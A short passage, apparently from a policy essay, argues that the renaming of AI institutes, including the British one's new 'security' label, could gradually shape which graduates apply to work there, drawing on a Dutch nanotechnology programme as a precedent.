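Several of these judgements could change. The Dutch nanotechnology programme's label took years to have its full effect, and most of the new names in the table are less than two years old. A label also affects who applies for a job. A graduate who worries about rogue AI might not look for work at a "security" institute, and one who studies bias now has good reason not to. If so, the British institute's staff could gradually match its new name, even without further instructions from ministers.
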